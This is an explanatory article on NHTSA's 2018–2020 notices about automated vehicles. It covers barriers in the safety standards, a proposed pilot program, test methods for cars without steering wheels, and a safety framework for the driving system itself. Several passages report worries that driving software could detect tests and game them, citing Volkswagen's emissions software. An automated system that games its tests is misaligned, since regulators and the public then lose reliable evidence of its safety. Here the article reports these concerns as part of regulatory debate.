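# NHTSA's 2018–2020 notices on regulatory barriers to automated vehicles and a safety framework for automated driving

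## Why federal rules assumed a human driver, and what NHTSA asked in 2018

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, sets safety standards for new vehicles. Between January 2018 and December 2020, it published four notices asking the public how those standards should treat vehicles that drive themselves. None of the notices changed any rules. The first, in January 2018, concerned rules that might prevent the use of cars with no steering wheel or pedals. In October 2018, NHTSA asked about a national pilot program for self-driving vehicles. It asked in May 2019 how to run its safety tests on cars that nobody can steer, and in December 2020 how the government should judge the driving system itself.

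An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task on a sustained basis, even if only under set conditions. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the term ADS covers Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need one within its set conditions, and a Level 5 system isn't restricted to set conditions. Most of NHTSA's January 2018 questions concerned vehicles without manual controls, which only an ADS can drive and which have no steering wheel, pedals or gear selector.

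### How the US regulates vehicle safety

NHTSA draws its powers from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act). Its main instrument is the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS), which sets a binding national minimum for some aspect of vehicle performance, such as braking or crash protection, and the test NHTSA uses to check it. More than 60 were in force in 2018. Under the Safety Act, a standard must be practicable in both technology and cost, meet a need for safety, and be objective. NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) explains that a standard is objective if identical tests in identical conditions give identical results and compliance is determined by measurement rather than opinion. An amended standard must satisfy the same conditions as a new one, so NHTSA cannot simply delete "steering wheel"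 from a test procedure. It has to find another procedure that gives repeatable results, which often takes research.

Under a system called self-certification, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet every applicable standard. No federal official approves a car model before it goes on sale, and NHTSA tests some vehicles afterwards. Companies need not run NHTSA's own tests, but they may not certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, they have reason to know that the certificate is false. The published tests still matter because companies can see from them exactly how NHTSA will test their vehicles, and because NHTSA cannot enforce a standard that it has no way to check.

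Changing a standard is slow. NHTSA may begin with a request for comment, in which it asks the public questions without proposing anything, or with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an optional step to gather views before drafting a rule. It must normally publish a proposed rule with the text it intends to adopt, and take comments on it, before issuing a final rule. In *Pilot Program for Collaborative Research on Motor Vehicles With High or Full Driving Automation* (2018), NHTSA estimated that the whole process, including research, takes six to eight years or more, and conceded that this pace was "incompatible" with the speed of the technology.

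NHTSA has two quicker routes. It can issue a letter interpreting an existing standard, though it cannot change the standard's plain meaning. It can also grant an exemption, permission to sell or operate a limited number of vehicles that do not meet a standard. Under section 30113 of the vehicle safety law as it stood in 2018, a manufacturer of any size could apply for one by showing, among other possible grounds, that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as a compliant one and that the exemption served the public interest. The exemption lasted up to two years, was renewable, and covered no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in any twelve months.

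### The driver in the standards

None of this prohibited an ADS itself, as NHTSA stated explicitly in its January request for comment, *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2018): "nothing in the existing FMVSS prohibit ADS." A manufacturer that kept the steering wheel, pedals and ordinary seating could add an ADS and certify the car as before. No standard specified how well the ADS had to drive.

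NHTSA wrote almost all of its standards when it could assume that a person would sit in the left front seat and drive, so it required controls within the driver's reach and warning lights within the driver's sight. These requirements became a problem when designers removed the controls. Unusual seating raised a separate problem. In a 1986 letter about a Subaru with two suspension heights, NHTSA had reserved the right to test a vehicle in either mode. By the same reasoning, a car that passed its tests with the seats facing forward might have to pass them again with the seats turned around.

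In August 2015 NHTSA hired the Volpe Center, the Transportation Department's research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to find out how much the federal safety standards assumed a human driver. The Volpe team first looked for any explicit or implicit reference to a driver, then checked the standards against 13 hypothetical vehicles, from cars with limited automation to driverless designs with novel cabins. Their March 2016 report flagged 32 of 63 standards as possible obstacles for fully self-driving vehicles with no driver controls or a novel design. For a conventional car with an ADS, they found only two: the standard on theft and rollaway (No. 114), which ties the gear selector to a key and the service brake, and the standard on light-vehicle brakes (No. 135), which calls for a foot control. The count of 32 is generous because the team meant to be as inclusive as possible. It includes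 the standard on the flammability of interior materials as well as the one on rear visibility, where the test procedure depends on the position of a driver's eyes.

Meanwhile, in November 2015, Google asked NHTSA directly how it could certify a car with no steering wheel, throttle pedal or brake pedal. It did not want to add these controls because it thought passengers who tried to override the system could make the car less safe. Federal regulations define a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system." Google suggested that NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for such a car, apply it to the ADS, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position whoever sat there.

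NHTSA chose to treat the ADS as the driver in a February 2016 reply titled *Google -- compiled response to 12 Nov 15 interp request*. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is whatever does. But this "does not end the inquiry," and it left compliance with many provisions unresolved. The brake standard says that the brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control," which treating the ADS as the driver could not satisfy, so Google would need a new rule or an exemption. NHTSA agreed that warning lights could be "visible" to the ADS, and that the ADS could receive the rearward view that mirrors give a driver. But it had no test for either, and it held that without one it could not treat the car as compliant, however well the system might work.

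That last step is open to question, because manufacturers do not have to run NHTSA's tests and so might be able to certify on other evidence. NHTSA answered that its power to enforce a standard depends on having a procedure to check compliance. It asked the public about this point in January 2018.

General Motors (GM) asked for an exemption instead. In a petition that NHTSA received on January 11, 2018, GM sorted the requirements that assume a human driver into three groups: those for features a driver operates, such as the controls; those for information a driver needs, such as warning lights; and those that protect the people inside, such as air bags. GM argued that its car needed only the protective features. The ADS would control the car and receive the information, and the left front seat would get the protection that the standards require for the right front seat. Some equipment belongs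 in more than one group, however. NHTSA later pointed out that outside mirrors, which it had required for the driver, also help passengers see whether they can safely get out of a parked car.

### The January 2018 request for comment

NHTSA signed its request for comment the day before GM's petition arrived, and published it on January 18. In the first 18 of its 22 questions, NHTSA asked which barriers existed, whether the Volpe team and the Google letter had identified them correctly, and whether it could remove any by interpretation alone. The other four were about research, including which parts industry should do and what should come first.

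Human test drivers perform the stopping-distance test on a track, and nobody had settled how to tell a car without pedals to perform it. To test electronic stability control, which helps keep a car from skidding out of control, NHTSA uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a set pattern. This test cannot start in a car without a steering wheel. NHTSA also worried that if a test course always presented the same dummy pedestrians at the same places and times, a developer could cheat by programming the car to stop on schedule without using its sensors.

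For each barrier, NHTSA saw a choice between adapting the requirement to vehicles without manual controls and dropping it for them. The choice can be difficult for warning lights. With nobody driving, perhaps nobody needs to see that a tire is low, but the ADS might still need that information. Whether passengers need the warning might also depend on whether the car has an emergency stop button or carries only parcels. NHTSA's stated aim was to keep the level of safety that the standards already required, but this leaves open how much a requirement written for a driver contributes to safety in a vehicle without one.

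NHTSA justified the effort by saying that an ADS might save lives, and cited an estimate that human error or choice was the "critical reason" in 94 percent of crashes. The estimate comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which examined a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes involving light vehicles between 2005 and 2007, representing about 2.2 million nationwide. The survey defines the critical reason as the last event in the chain of causes. Investigators assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle fault in about 2 percent, and to the environment, such as a slick road, in another 2 percent. A badly designed road or worn brakes could have come earlier in the chain, so the figure does not mean that drivers alone caused 94 percent of crashes. It also does not mean that an ADS would prevent those crashes. The most common driver error, at about 41 percent,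 was a failure to recognize something, which can happen to an ADS too. NHTSA's October 2018 and May 2019 notices refer only to "a large number of crashes."

NHTSA received roughly 100 submissions from carmakers, suppliers, unions, insurers, state governments, safety groups and individuals. Vehicle manufacturers and technology companies wanted the agency to act quickly. According to NHTSA's summary, which named no companies, they urged it to use interpretations and exemptions in the near term instead of relying on rulemaking, and to deal first with conventional vehicles that carry an ADS.

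Supporters of removing the barriers disagreed about how to do it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a pro-market policy group, argued in *CEI Comments to NHTSA on Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles with Automated Driving System* that interpretations and exemptions should serve only as "temporary mechanisms." It said that an interpretation is nonbinding and covers one company's facts, while exemptions need case-by-case approval. The institute believed self-certification would keep working for automated vehicles only if NHTSA made the necessary rules. It added that the federal standards were aging anyway, as they incorporated 257 private technical standards by reference, with a median edition year of 1980.

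Some safety advocates told NHTSA to write standards for the ADS itself before it removed any barrier. Hersman (2018), in *Comment letter to National Highway Traffic Safety Administration on vehicle automation challenges*, took a milder position. She was president of the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that works to prevent accidental deaths, and she supported automation but warned that "we should not rush to remove safety requirements, especially occupant protections." Automated cars would share the road with tens of millions of ordinary ones for decades, and their passengers would still need seat belts and air bags. She also thought the request "premature," because NHTSA had only recently hired researchers at Virginia Tech to develop replacement tests. NHTSA expected alternatives for many of the standards within 12 months. Waiting for the full results would have taken far longer, because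 a fourth volume of the research, Stowe, Kizyma and colleagues' *FMVSS considerations for vehicles with automated driving systems* (2025), did not come out until December 2025.

In its *Comments Concerning Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2018), the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund asked that no Level 5 vehicle require its occupants to operate controls or see outside, since this would exclude people who cannot drive and who stood to gain a great deal from such vehicles. When NHTSA asked about barriers that earlier reviews had missed, the group named the standards for wheelchair lifts. On public vehicles, these standards require the lift controls to be placed where the operator can see the passenger directly, but a driverless shuttle may have no operator on board.

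NHTSA replied in May 2019. It told the manufacturers that it was already using interpretations and exemptions where they fit, and was also pursuing rules because some problems were in the text of the standards. It acknowledged to the advocates that the "unique aspects of ADSs warrant further research" before it could decide how to regulate them. In the meantime, it would consider only how to amend the existing standards for vehicles without manual controls.

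### The October 2018 notice on a pilot program

NHTSA lacked data on how an ADS performs in real traffic, and its October 2018 advance notice considered a program to collect it. Companies would run Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles on public roads and share what they learned. The program would cover only light-duty vehicles, perhaps across different climates, terrains and traffic densities. Each vehicle would have a defined operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, in which its ADS is designed to work. NHTSA raised the idea that a car able to drive itself safely only below 30 miles per hour should be unable to drive itself any faster. The agency stressed that it had not decided whether to create the program and promised a second round of comments before deciding.

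Applicants might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Once admitted, they might have to report crashes within 24 hours. NHTSA also listed other data it might require, including miles driven by type of road and weather, near misses, occasions when the system handed back control or stopped, sensor data from each crash or near miss, and the reasons for software updates. It asked how to balance the amount of data it wanted against the amount it could use, given estimates that each vehicle would generate terabytes a day.

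The legal design relied on exemptions. The Safety Act governs the making and sale of vehicles but does not prohibit their use, so once NHTSA exempts a car, the terms of the exemption are its main means of ensuring that the car operates safely. Those terms could include reporting duties, which NHTSA considered extending beyond the exemption period because the cars would have driven only a small part of their lifetime mileage by the time it ended. Besides section 30113, which has a cap of 2,500 vehicles, NHTSA considered using section 30114, which allows exemptions for research, demonstrations, training and similar purposes. It had used section 30114 mainly for vehicles made abroad and was examining whether it could extend that use to domestic ones. Section 30122 also offered a way to exempt cars whose brake pedals or other required parts retract while the ADS drives.

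Securing America's Future Energy (2018), an energy-security group in Washington, supported the pilot as a fair trade. Companies would get a clearer path to deploying vehicles without manual controls, and the government would get evidence for future standards. The group wanted the program to be voluntary and very broad, including trucks. It also wanted to limit reporting by requiring each request for data to fill a "concrete and specific research or regulatory need."

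The Competitive Enterprise Institute was less enthusiastic about the pilot program. In *CEI Comments on NHTSA AV Pilot Program*, it warned that a program repeating what companies already did risked crowding out private research. If NHTSA went ahead, the institute said, it should choose the vehicles that conform least to the standards, such as those with screens instead of windows, because these would have the most trouble winning ordinary exemptions. The institute also argued that meaningful relief required Congress to raise the annual cap.

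In October 2018 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group founded in 1970, filed its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2018), which asked NHTSA to require safety information from companies testing on public roads. Two months later, in its *Comment on AV Pilot Program* (2018), the group argued that NHTSA should adopt safety rules before going ahead with the pilot. It proposed licensing the developer as the car's operator, in stages modeled on a driver's license. With the equivalent of a learner's permit, a company could leave the test track for approved roads with only its own staff aboard. A provisional license would let the company drive in a wider area, and it would need a full license to carry the public.

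This would have been a sharp break with self-certification, since an examiner would have to pass each system before it reached the road. The Center also wanted statistically significant proof that the cars were safer than comparable ones with human drivers, which is hard to gather except on public roads. Its stages partly address this difficulty, because a company's access would grow with its evidence. The Center's doubts about NHTSA's approach had some merit, because a pilot built on exemptions depends on officials being able to tell whether an exempted car is as safe as an ordinary one, and NHTSA was asking the public in the same notice what method to use for that comparison.

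The commenters also disagreed about the law. Securing America's Future Energy called exemptions under section 30114 essential to the pilot, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute cited the Google letter as support for letting domestic manufacturers use them. The Center for Auto Safety read the section as covering one vehicle per application and called its use for fleets a "loophole." The Google letter only weakly supports the wider reading, because NHTSA mentioned section 30114 in a single sentence, together with a test of equivalent safety that belongs to section 30113. The Center also complained that the public still had not seen GM's section 30113 petition eleven months after GM filed it, although by the Center's account NHTSA had to disclose an application within 10 days of filing.

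## The 2019 notice: how to test a car that has no steering wheel or pedals

On May 28, 2019, NHTSA issued an advance notice on one part of the problem it had described in January 2018. The notice covered only the crash avoidance standards (the 100s), which deal with equipment such as brakes, tires, lights and electronic stability control. NHTSA planned separate notices for the standards that protect people during a crash (the 200s) and for the rules on warning lights. It also limited the discussion to vehicles with ordinary seating and no manual controls, and left for later any cars that can travel equally well in either direction or whose passengers sit facing each other.

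NHTSA asked how it could test whether a car without manual controls meets the standards for brakes and stability control. On the same day, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, published a companion notice on barriers to automated vehicles, as described in Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA, FMCSA release advanced notices of proposed rule-making regarding autonomous driving systems* (2019).

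NHTSA sorted most of the barriers in the 100 series into three types. A standard may require a manual control, it may not require one but NHTSA uses one in the test, or it may use a term such as "driver" that becomes unclear when nobody on board can drive. One standard can contain several barriers. The lighting standard (No. 108), for example, requires a control for the turn signals, and NHTSA's test also uses it. The only barrier in the tire-pressure standard (No. 138) is its test, in which somebody must drive the car along a set public route. Unclear terms affect all of NHTSA's standards, so the agency left them for later and worked through one example of each of the other two types.

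### The brake pedal

The standard on light-vehicle brakes (No. 135) is mostly about stopping distance. According to Stowe and colleagues, its main limits require a car traveling at 100 km/h (62 mph) to stop within 70 meters when its brakes are working normally, 85 meters when the antilock system has failed, and 168 meters when a hydraulic circuit has failed. The standard also contains the foot-control requirement that NHTSA had told Google it could not remove through interpretation.

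NHTSA gave three reasons for the brake pedal: braking with a foot lets drivers keep the best possible control of the steering, drivers always know where to find the brake, and a leg can push harder than an arm if the brakes have no power assistance. The third reason already mattered much less because nearly all new cars have power brakes, and none of the three matters much in a car that no human drives.

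NHTSA was also concerned that the standard assumes a human driver will reliably brake to avoid obstacles. The standard measures how quickly a car stops once someone brakes, but not whether anyone brakes when needed. Removing the pedal does not lengthen the stopping distance, but it leaves no driver to decide when to brake, and no federal standard required an ADS to brake for anything. Many companies had nonetheless asked NHTSA in 2018 to simply delete the reference to a foot control.

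NHTSA set out four options for this and similar requirements:

- keep the requirement for all vehicles, if they all need the control for safety, even where it duplicates something the ADS does;
- drop or change the requirement for all vehicles, if none of them needs the control any longer;
- keep it for conventional vehicles and exempt vehicles without manual controls;
- keep it for conventional vehicles and require a different control, which no human operates, in vehicles without manual controls.

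TechFreedom and the R Street Institute (2019), two think tanks that favor light regulation, preferred a different control. They thought leftover pedals could create safety problems, and that a separate requirement would be the first step toward rules designed for automated vehicles.

The Center for Auto Safety (2019) wanted every vehicle to have manual controls that would override the ADS whenever someone used them. The controls could fold away when not in use. The Center listed occasions when a person would need to move a car that could not move itself: a police officer waves traffic the wrong way around a crash, an attendant directs cars into an unmarked field, or a mechanic needs the car in a service bay. The Center made a good case that somebody must be able to move the car, and NHTSA expected some manufacturers to allow for this on dealers' lots and during maintenance. A technician with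 a handheld controller could handle many of these cases without a steering wheel. The controller would be less help to a passenger whose car has stopped beside a burning wreck, another of the Center's examples.

The think tanks and the Center for Auto Safety both wanted separate rules for automated vehicles, the think tanks in place of requirements written for human drivers and the Center in addition to them. The Center pointed out that NHTSA already had separate standards for motorcycles. In *CEI Comments on NHTSA ADS-DV ANPRM*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Scribner supported special definitions for vehicles without manual controls only if NHTSA could not modernize its general test procedures in a reasonable time. In 2026 NHTSA proposed to exempt vehicles that no human ever drives from the brake-control requirement while keeping the same stopping distances.

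### The stability control test

Electronic stability control works by braking individual wheels. The standard that covers it in light vehicles (No. 126) does not require a steering wheel, but the test needs one. Testers first find how far they must turn the steering wheel to make the car corner at 0.3 g, or three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. A steering machine then uses multiples of that angle to make the car swerve. It turns the steering wheel one way and then the other, holds it there briefly, and returns it to the center.

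The car must enter this maneuver at 50 mph, plus or minus 1. The swerve makes the car rotate, and the speed of that rotation is its yaw rate. One second after the steering ends, the yaw rate must be no more than 35 percent of its peak.

Since the standard is about how the car moves, NHTSA thought it could rewrite the test procedure without weakening the standard. It might specify the front wheels' angle instead of the steering wheel's, or send commands to another part of the steering system. It also considered an obstacle course, but making one repeatable enough would take considerable research. Whichever measurement it chose, NHTSA would still need a way to make the car swerve.

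The agency listed six possible methods, based on its own analysis and ideas that commenters had raised briefly in 2018. The views below from GM, Mercedes-Benz, the parts supplier ZF, Ford and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers (a trade group) come from the 2018 docket, as NHTSA quoted them in the notice. Those from the think tanks and the Center for Auto Safety come from their replies to the 2019 notice. NHTSA extended the deadline for those replies by 30 days, to August 28, after a transit association asked for more time. It received 38 comments, according to the Federal Register (2019), compared with roughly 100 on the 2018 request.

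### Methods that test the car itself

Under the simplest method, **normal operation**, NHTSA would buy a car from a dealer, enter a destination as a customer would, and observe the result. This suits the tire-pressure test, where the ADS could drive the public route. It does not suit the stability test, because a passenger may have no way to make the car swerve violently. An ADS with a top speed of 35 mph also could not reach that test's 50 mph entry speed. Other systems might not operate on a test track at all. NHTSA had already had this problem with Super Cruise, GM's driver-assistance system, which does not switch on at most test tracks because their roads are outside its ODD.

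NHTSA quoted no manufacturer on normal operation. TechFreedom and the R Street Institute called it the best guide to how the cars would behave in practice but thought it would take millions of miles of driving to find defects. That objection is fair when normal operation is used to judge an ADS, but weaker for a short track test of one component, which was all that NHTSA was trying to replace. The Center for Auto Safety agreed with NHTSA about buying cars from dealers and said that only tests of unmodified cars were valid. But it wanted testers to drive the cars using built-in manual controls, so its version of normal operation would leave the existing test unchanged.

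With a **pre-programmed test mode**, the manufacturer would store test maneuvers in the car and an engineer would pick one from a menu. GM and ZF suggested in 2018 that something like this could work. NHTSA thought the car could perform the swerve precisely, and that the cost might be low because manufacturers could reuse programs from their own development work.

Mercedes-Benz and the Alliance were more doubtful. They warned that a car built for low speeds might be unable to perform the faster maneuvers even in test mode, and that someone would have to give it maps of the proving ground. They also thought a test mode could give attackers a way into the car. NHTSA added that testers could not adjust a fixed program for a particular track surface, so results might vary more between tracks. The car would also have to return to the starting point between runs without getting in the way of other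 traffic. An emergency stop would make the test safer, but NHTSA worried that it too might create a security risk.

The Center for Auto Safety objected that a test mode would let a car's software detect when the car was being tested. It cited Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran to get better results. NHTSA planned to check the maneuvers with ordinary instruments, but these would show only how the car moved in test mode, not whether its stability control worked the same way on the road. The Center thought NHTSA would need to audit the software to be sure, which would probably eliminate any savings. Keeping the steering wheel would not rule out cheating either, since Volkswagen's software had detected tests without a test mode.

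With **external control**, an engineer inside or outside the car would send steering, braking and acceleration commands from a separate device, over a cable or by radio. GM and ZF both suggested in 2018 that a human could pilot the car remotely. GM proposed that NHTSA work with industry on suitable devices, and ZF expected these cars to have other ways of taking commands anyway, such as an emergency stop button. For the stability test, the device could send the steering pattern that a machine now applies to the wheel. Unlike the test menu, external control would also let engineers move the car around the site.

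NHTSA did not know whether the industry would agree on one connection that worked with every car, or how to keep unauthorized people from using it. The Center for Auto Safety thought a common connection was very unlikely to appear soon, and opposed developing one because software could treat the connection as a signal that a test had begun. TechFreedom and the R Street Institute accepted external control for testing parts such as brakes and transmissions, but complained that it would never reveal an ADS that shifted into park on a busy highway. This is true, but the existing standards do not check human drivers for such mistakes either, because states do that through driver licensing.

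### Methods that replace the test or the car

In a **simulation**, NHTSA would run the swerve on a computer, perhaps with some of the car's real parts connected to it. Mercedes-Benz argued in 2018 that the stability test was already a kind of simulation, since the machine applies a standard set of steering inputs to every car. The Alliance saw simulation as a short-term solution and suggested that industry and NHTSA develop a tool together, and that the agency could then validate it.

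NHTSA worried most about validating simulations. An accurate model would have to include the tires, suspension, brakes, sensors and road surface, as well as control software that manufacturers keep secret. NHTSA might be able to confirm the results only by running the test that the simulation was supposed to replace. Physical tests had also revealed mistakes that a model of the intended design could miss, such as a suspension change that accidentally altered how the stability control worked. The agency thought simulation might play a larger part in future standards for the ADS, which would have to cover far more situations than anyone could test on a track.

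The Center for Auto Safety would accept simulated results only within a range that physical tests had already covered. It cited the Sergeant York, an automated anti-aircraft gun that locked onto a reviewing stand full of officers and reporters during a demonstration because moisture had affected its radar. Neither the simulations nor the earlier physical tests had allowed for moisture, so the example is as much a warning about narrow physical testing as about simulation. TechFreedom and the R Street Institute were more favorable to simulation and suggested that NHTSA could deliberately introduce faults, such as conflicting map data, to check that manufacturers were not gaming the tests.

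NHTSA already used **technical documentation** for one part of the stability standard because it had never found a repeatable test for understeer, which is when a car turns less sharply than the driver intends. If NHTSA asks, manufacturers must provide diagrams and an explanation of how their system limits understeer. NHTSA described this approach as a last resort.

In 2018 the Alliance and GM said that documents were well suited to requirements without a performance figure, such as the rule that the system must be able to brake each wheel. GM also wanted to keep the performance limits in both the brake and stability standards but let manufacturers report how they had certified to them. The Alliance recommended documentation for the swerve test in the near term, while researchers worked out how to adapt the test. Mercedes-Benz thought this was possible but would mean more work for both manufacturers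 and NHTSA. NHTSA objected that documents cannot show that the cars on the road match the design, or that they would pass the tests.

TechFreedom and the R Street Institute thought no single method was enough. They wanted NHTSA to start with documents, move on to simulations if necessary, and then run physical tests where the earlier steps had pointed to a high risk. This would save money, but NHTSA would still need a way to make a car with no steering wheel swerve at 50 mph in a physical test.

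The last method was a **surrogate vehicle**, a version of the same car with a steering wheel and pedals. The Alliance suggested it for the stability test in 2018, and Ford agreed. The existing test could then go ahead unchanged. But if the surrogate failed, NHTSA might have trouble proving that the car without manual controls also broke the standard, because the two would differ in their automated driving equipment and possibly in other ways. The agency would need criteria, workable for every design, for judging whether two vehicles were similar enough. The surrogate would also have to be on sale in the United States, which would be a problem for a company that only makes vehicles without manual controls.

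NHTSA did not choose among the six methods in 2019. In December 2020, NHTSA (2020) made certification easier for manufacturers by withdrawing the part of its Google letter that said a company could not certify a car unless the agency could test it. Using the stability test as its example, NHTSA said that a manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care could rely on other evidence, including simulations or engineering analysis, to certify a car the agency could not test. The change did not remove the brake pedal requirement, which is in the standard itself. It also left NHTSA without a standard test to catch a manufacturer that had certified a noncompliant car.

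### The Virginia Tech project

The researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, whom NHTSA had hired in 2017, called each rewritten requirement a "technical translation." It was meant to keep the same performance standard for the vehicle without mentioning manual controls. In 2019 NHTSA expected the work to finish in mid-2021. The project eventually covered 81 standards in four volumes, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* of December 2025. The first two volumes appeared in April 2020 and January 2021, and the third in July 2025.

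The second volume examined all six test methods. Stowe and colleagues then tried two of them, external control by a human and pre-programmed control, on the brake and stability standards. For the brake tests, they used a 2013 Cadillac SRX they had modified so that a computer could drive it. They put a video-game steering wheel and pedals at the front passenger seat for the human tester. In each run, the car sped up to just over 100 km/h, coasted, shifted into neutral and then braked to a stop. The team did eight runs with each method under each of three conditions: normal brakes, engine off, and a failed antilock system.

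The stopping times were fairly consistent, which is encouraging because a federal standard must give repeatable results. Their standard deviation was within 8 percent of the average with either the car's own controls or the video-game controls, and within 3 percent when the computer ran the test. For the stability test, the team also ran the swerve by controlling the angle of the front wheels or the movement of the steering rack, which turns them, instead of the angle of the steering wheel. Three companies developing automated vehicles also tried the test methods on their own vehicles.

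The researchers concluded that both methods could be used for a representative sample of NHTSA's tests, but the researchers had full access to the software in their own car. In a commercial vehicle, the ADS might block some tests. The brake standard, for example, requires testers to disable part of the braking system and then drive at speed. A human driver can ignore the warning light, but an ADS that detects the fault may prevent the car from moving. Stowe and colleagues expected that, at least in the near term, NHTSA would probably need the manufacturer's help to run the tests. That would make it harder for the agency to test cars exactly as customers buy them, which gives some support to the Center for Auto Safety's concern about special access. The project's outside input came mostly from industry, and few public interest groups took part.

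## The December 2020 notice: how to judge the driving system itself

On December 3, 2020, NHTSA published an advance notice titled *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*. Its earlier notices had mostly concerned vehicle design, but NHTSA (2020) asked how to judge whether an ADS drives well enough. The agency called this change "a significant departure" from its previous notices. The new notice covered any ADS, including a Level 3 system in an ordinary car, whereas the earlier ones had concentrated on Levels 4 and 5.

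Nobody in the United States could yet buy a vehicle with an ADS. In July 2020, 66 companies held California permits to test such vehicles on public roads with a safety driver aboard, and two of them could also test without a safety driver. In the Phoenix area, one company gave a limited number of rides with no safety driver. NHTSA asked 25 questions about what to include in a safety "framework" that might combine guidance, consumer information, reporting duties and, eventually, new standards. It did not propose a standard for these systems in the notice. Comments were due by February 1, 2021, but NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety; Extension of Comment Period* (2021) moved the deadline to April 1 at the request of the law firm Venable.

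### The four core functions

NHTSA proposed to concentrate on four functions of an ADS: sensing, perception, planning and control. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road from between two parked cars. Sensing means collecting information, so the car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) must pick up the pedestrian. Perception means interpreting that information to recognize that the shape is a person and work out where the person is relative to the car. Planning means predicting where the pedestrian will go next and choosing what to do, such as braking or steering around them. Control means carrying out the plan with the brakes, steering and motor, and adjusting as new data arrive.

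An ADS could fail at any of these steps, and in each case a bystander would see only a car that did not stop. NHTSA therefore had to decide whether to set requirements for each function or only for the behavior of the whole car.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), successor to the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, wanted only the whole car to be tested. Its members included the makers of nearly 99 percent of the cars and light trucks sold in the country, as well as the ADS developers Cruise and Argo AI. It argued that regulators should measure "control" alone, because a car that drives a test route correctly must also have sensed, perceived and planned correctly. This stretches NHTSA's definition of control to cover the combined result of all four functions. Under NHTSA's definition, an ADS that decides not to stop for a pedestrian and drives on smoothly has good control,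 even if it hits the pedestrian.

UL (2021), a company that tests products and writes safety standards, reached a similar conclusion with a better argument. Compared with an ADS that just meets the minimum for each function, one with weaker sensing but much stronger perception might be safer overall and still fail the sensing requirement. UL also doubted that every ADS would divide neatly into four parts, since mapping, and predicting how other road users will move, could each belong in more than one.

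The National Society of Professional Engineers (2021) agreed with the four functions but wanted to know how they should work together. The Center for Auto Safety (2021) called the functions "a diversion." It wanted NHTSA to use the agency's existing crash databases to set an overall reliability requirement, and to let developers divide that requirement among components as they liked. So the industry and the Center, one of its main critics, both opposed separate requirements for each function, but the Center wanted a binding overall requirement soon and the carmakers did not.

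NHTSA said that the four functions might not be enough for safety. For example, an empty electric car can look parked when it is about to move, so people nearby need some way to tell. An ADS also has to detect its own faults, respond to police and firefighters, and stay safe after software updates.

### Engineering measures

An engineering measure is a test of the finished vehicle or system's safety performance. Most existing standards use such measures, but NHTSA had no settled measure of how safely an ADS drives, though its researchers were working on one.

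The Instantaneous Safety Metric, published in 2017, takes a snapshot of traffic and calculates the paths that the car and other road users could physically take over a short, fixed period, depending on how each steers, brakes or accelerates. It estimates the danger at that moment from the number or share of combinations of paths that end in a crash. Because there are so many combinations, the method needs a great deal of computing power. A later version, the Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM), can process data in real time. It assumes that the car under test makes the best possible response and that everyone else makes the worst possible choices.

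If the car is following a truck, for instance, MPrISM allows for the truck braking as hard as it can and calculates whether the car could still avoid a crash. An ADS that keeps a long gap would do well. But the calculation assumes a perfect response, so it cannot show how the ADS would actually respond. It may also be too strict about some ordinary situations. On a two-lane road, an oncoming driver could swerve across the center line at the last moment, and even the best response might not prevent a crash.

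NHTSA was also watching private efforts. Mobileye, an Intel company, had published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that expresses common-sense rules about safe distances, right of way and hidden objects as mathematics. The model is meant to keep a car from causing crashes while letting it drive as other people expect. The chip company NVIDIA had a similar model, the Safety Force Field.

The alternative to such rules is to count how often an ADS makes dangerous mistakes over millions of miles. UL recommended both approaches but said the industry had no accepted way to choose the statistical target. The Center for Auto Safety, citing RAND Corporation research, said road testing alone could not establish safety with high confidence in any reasonable time.

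### Process measures

A process measure is a requirement on how a developer finds and reduces risks while designing a system. NHTSA was interested in process measures because regulators can learn little from a single test of a finished car about how it will handle rare situations or how the design will hold up over the car's lifetime. The agency considered three private standards.

**ISO 26262** deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a software bug or a sensor that cuts out. For each hazard, engineers consider how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car will be in situations where the failure could cause harm, and how well a human driver could control the car after the failure. These factors determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets the safeguards and analysis required. The driver-control factor is a poor fit for a vehicle without manual controls,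 since nobody aboard can compensate for a failure.

**ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise even when no part of the system has failed. A camera may work as intended and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun, or a person may misuse the system in a way its designers could have foreseen. Developers have to look for such hazards and for situations their requirements left out. The standard was mainly for driver-assistance systems at Levels 1 and 2 and for emergency functions such as automatic braking. Higher levels might need additional measures.

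**UL 4600**, which UL published in April 2020, was primarily for ADSs. A developer following it writes a safety case made up of goals, arguments and evidence. One goal might be that the car can avoid a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The developer would then argue that the sensors, software and chosen speed make this possible, and might support the argument with evidence from simulations, track tests and road data.

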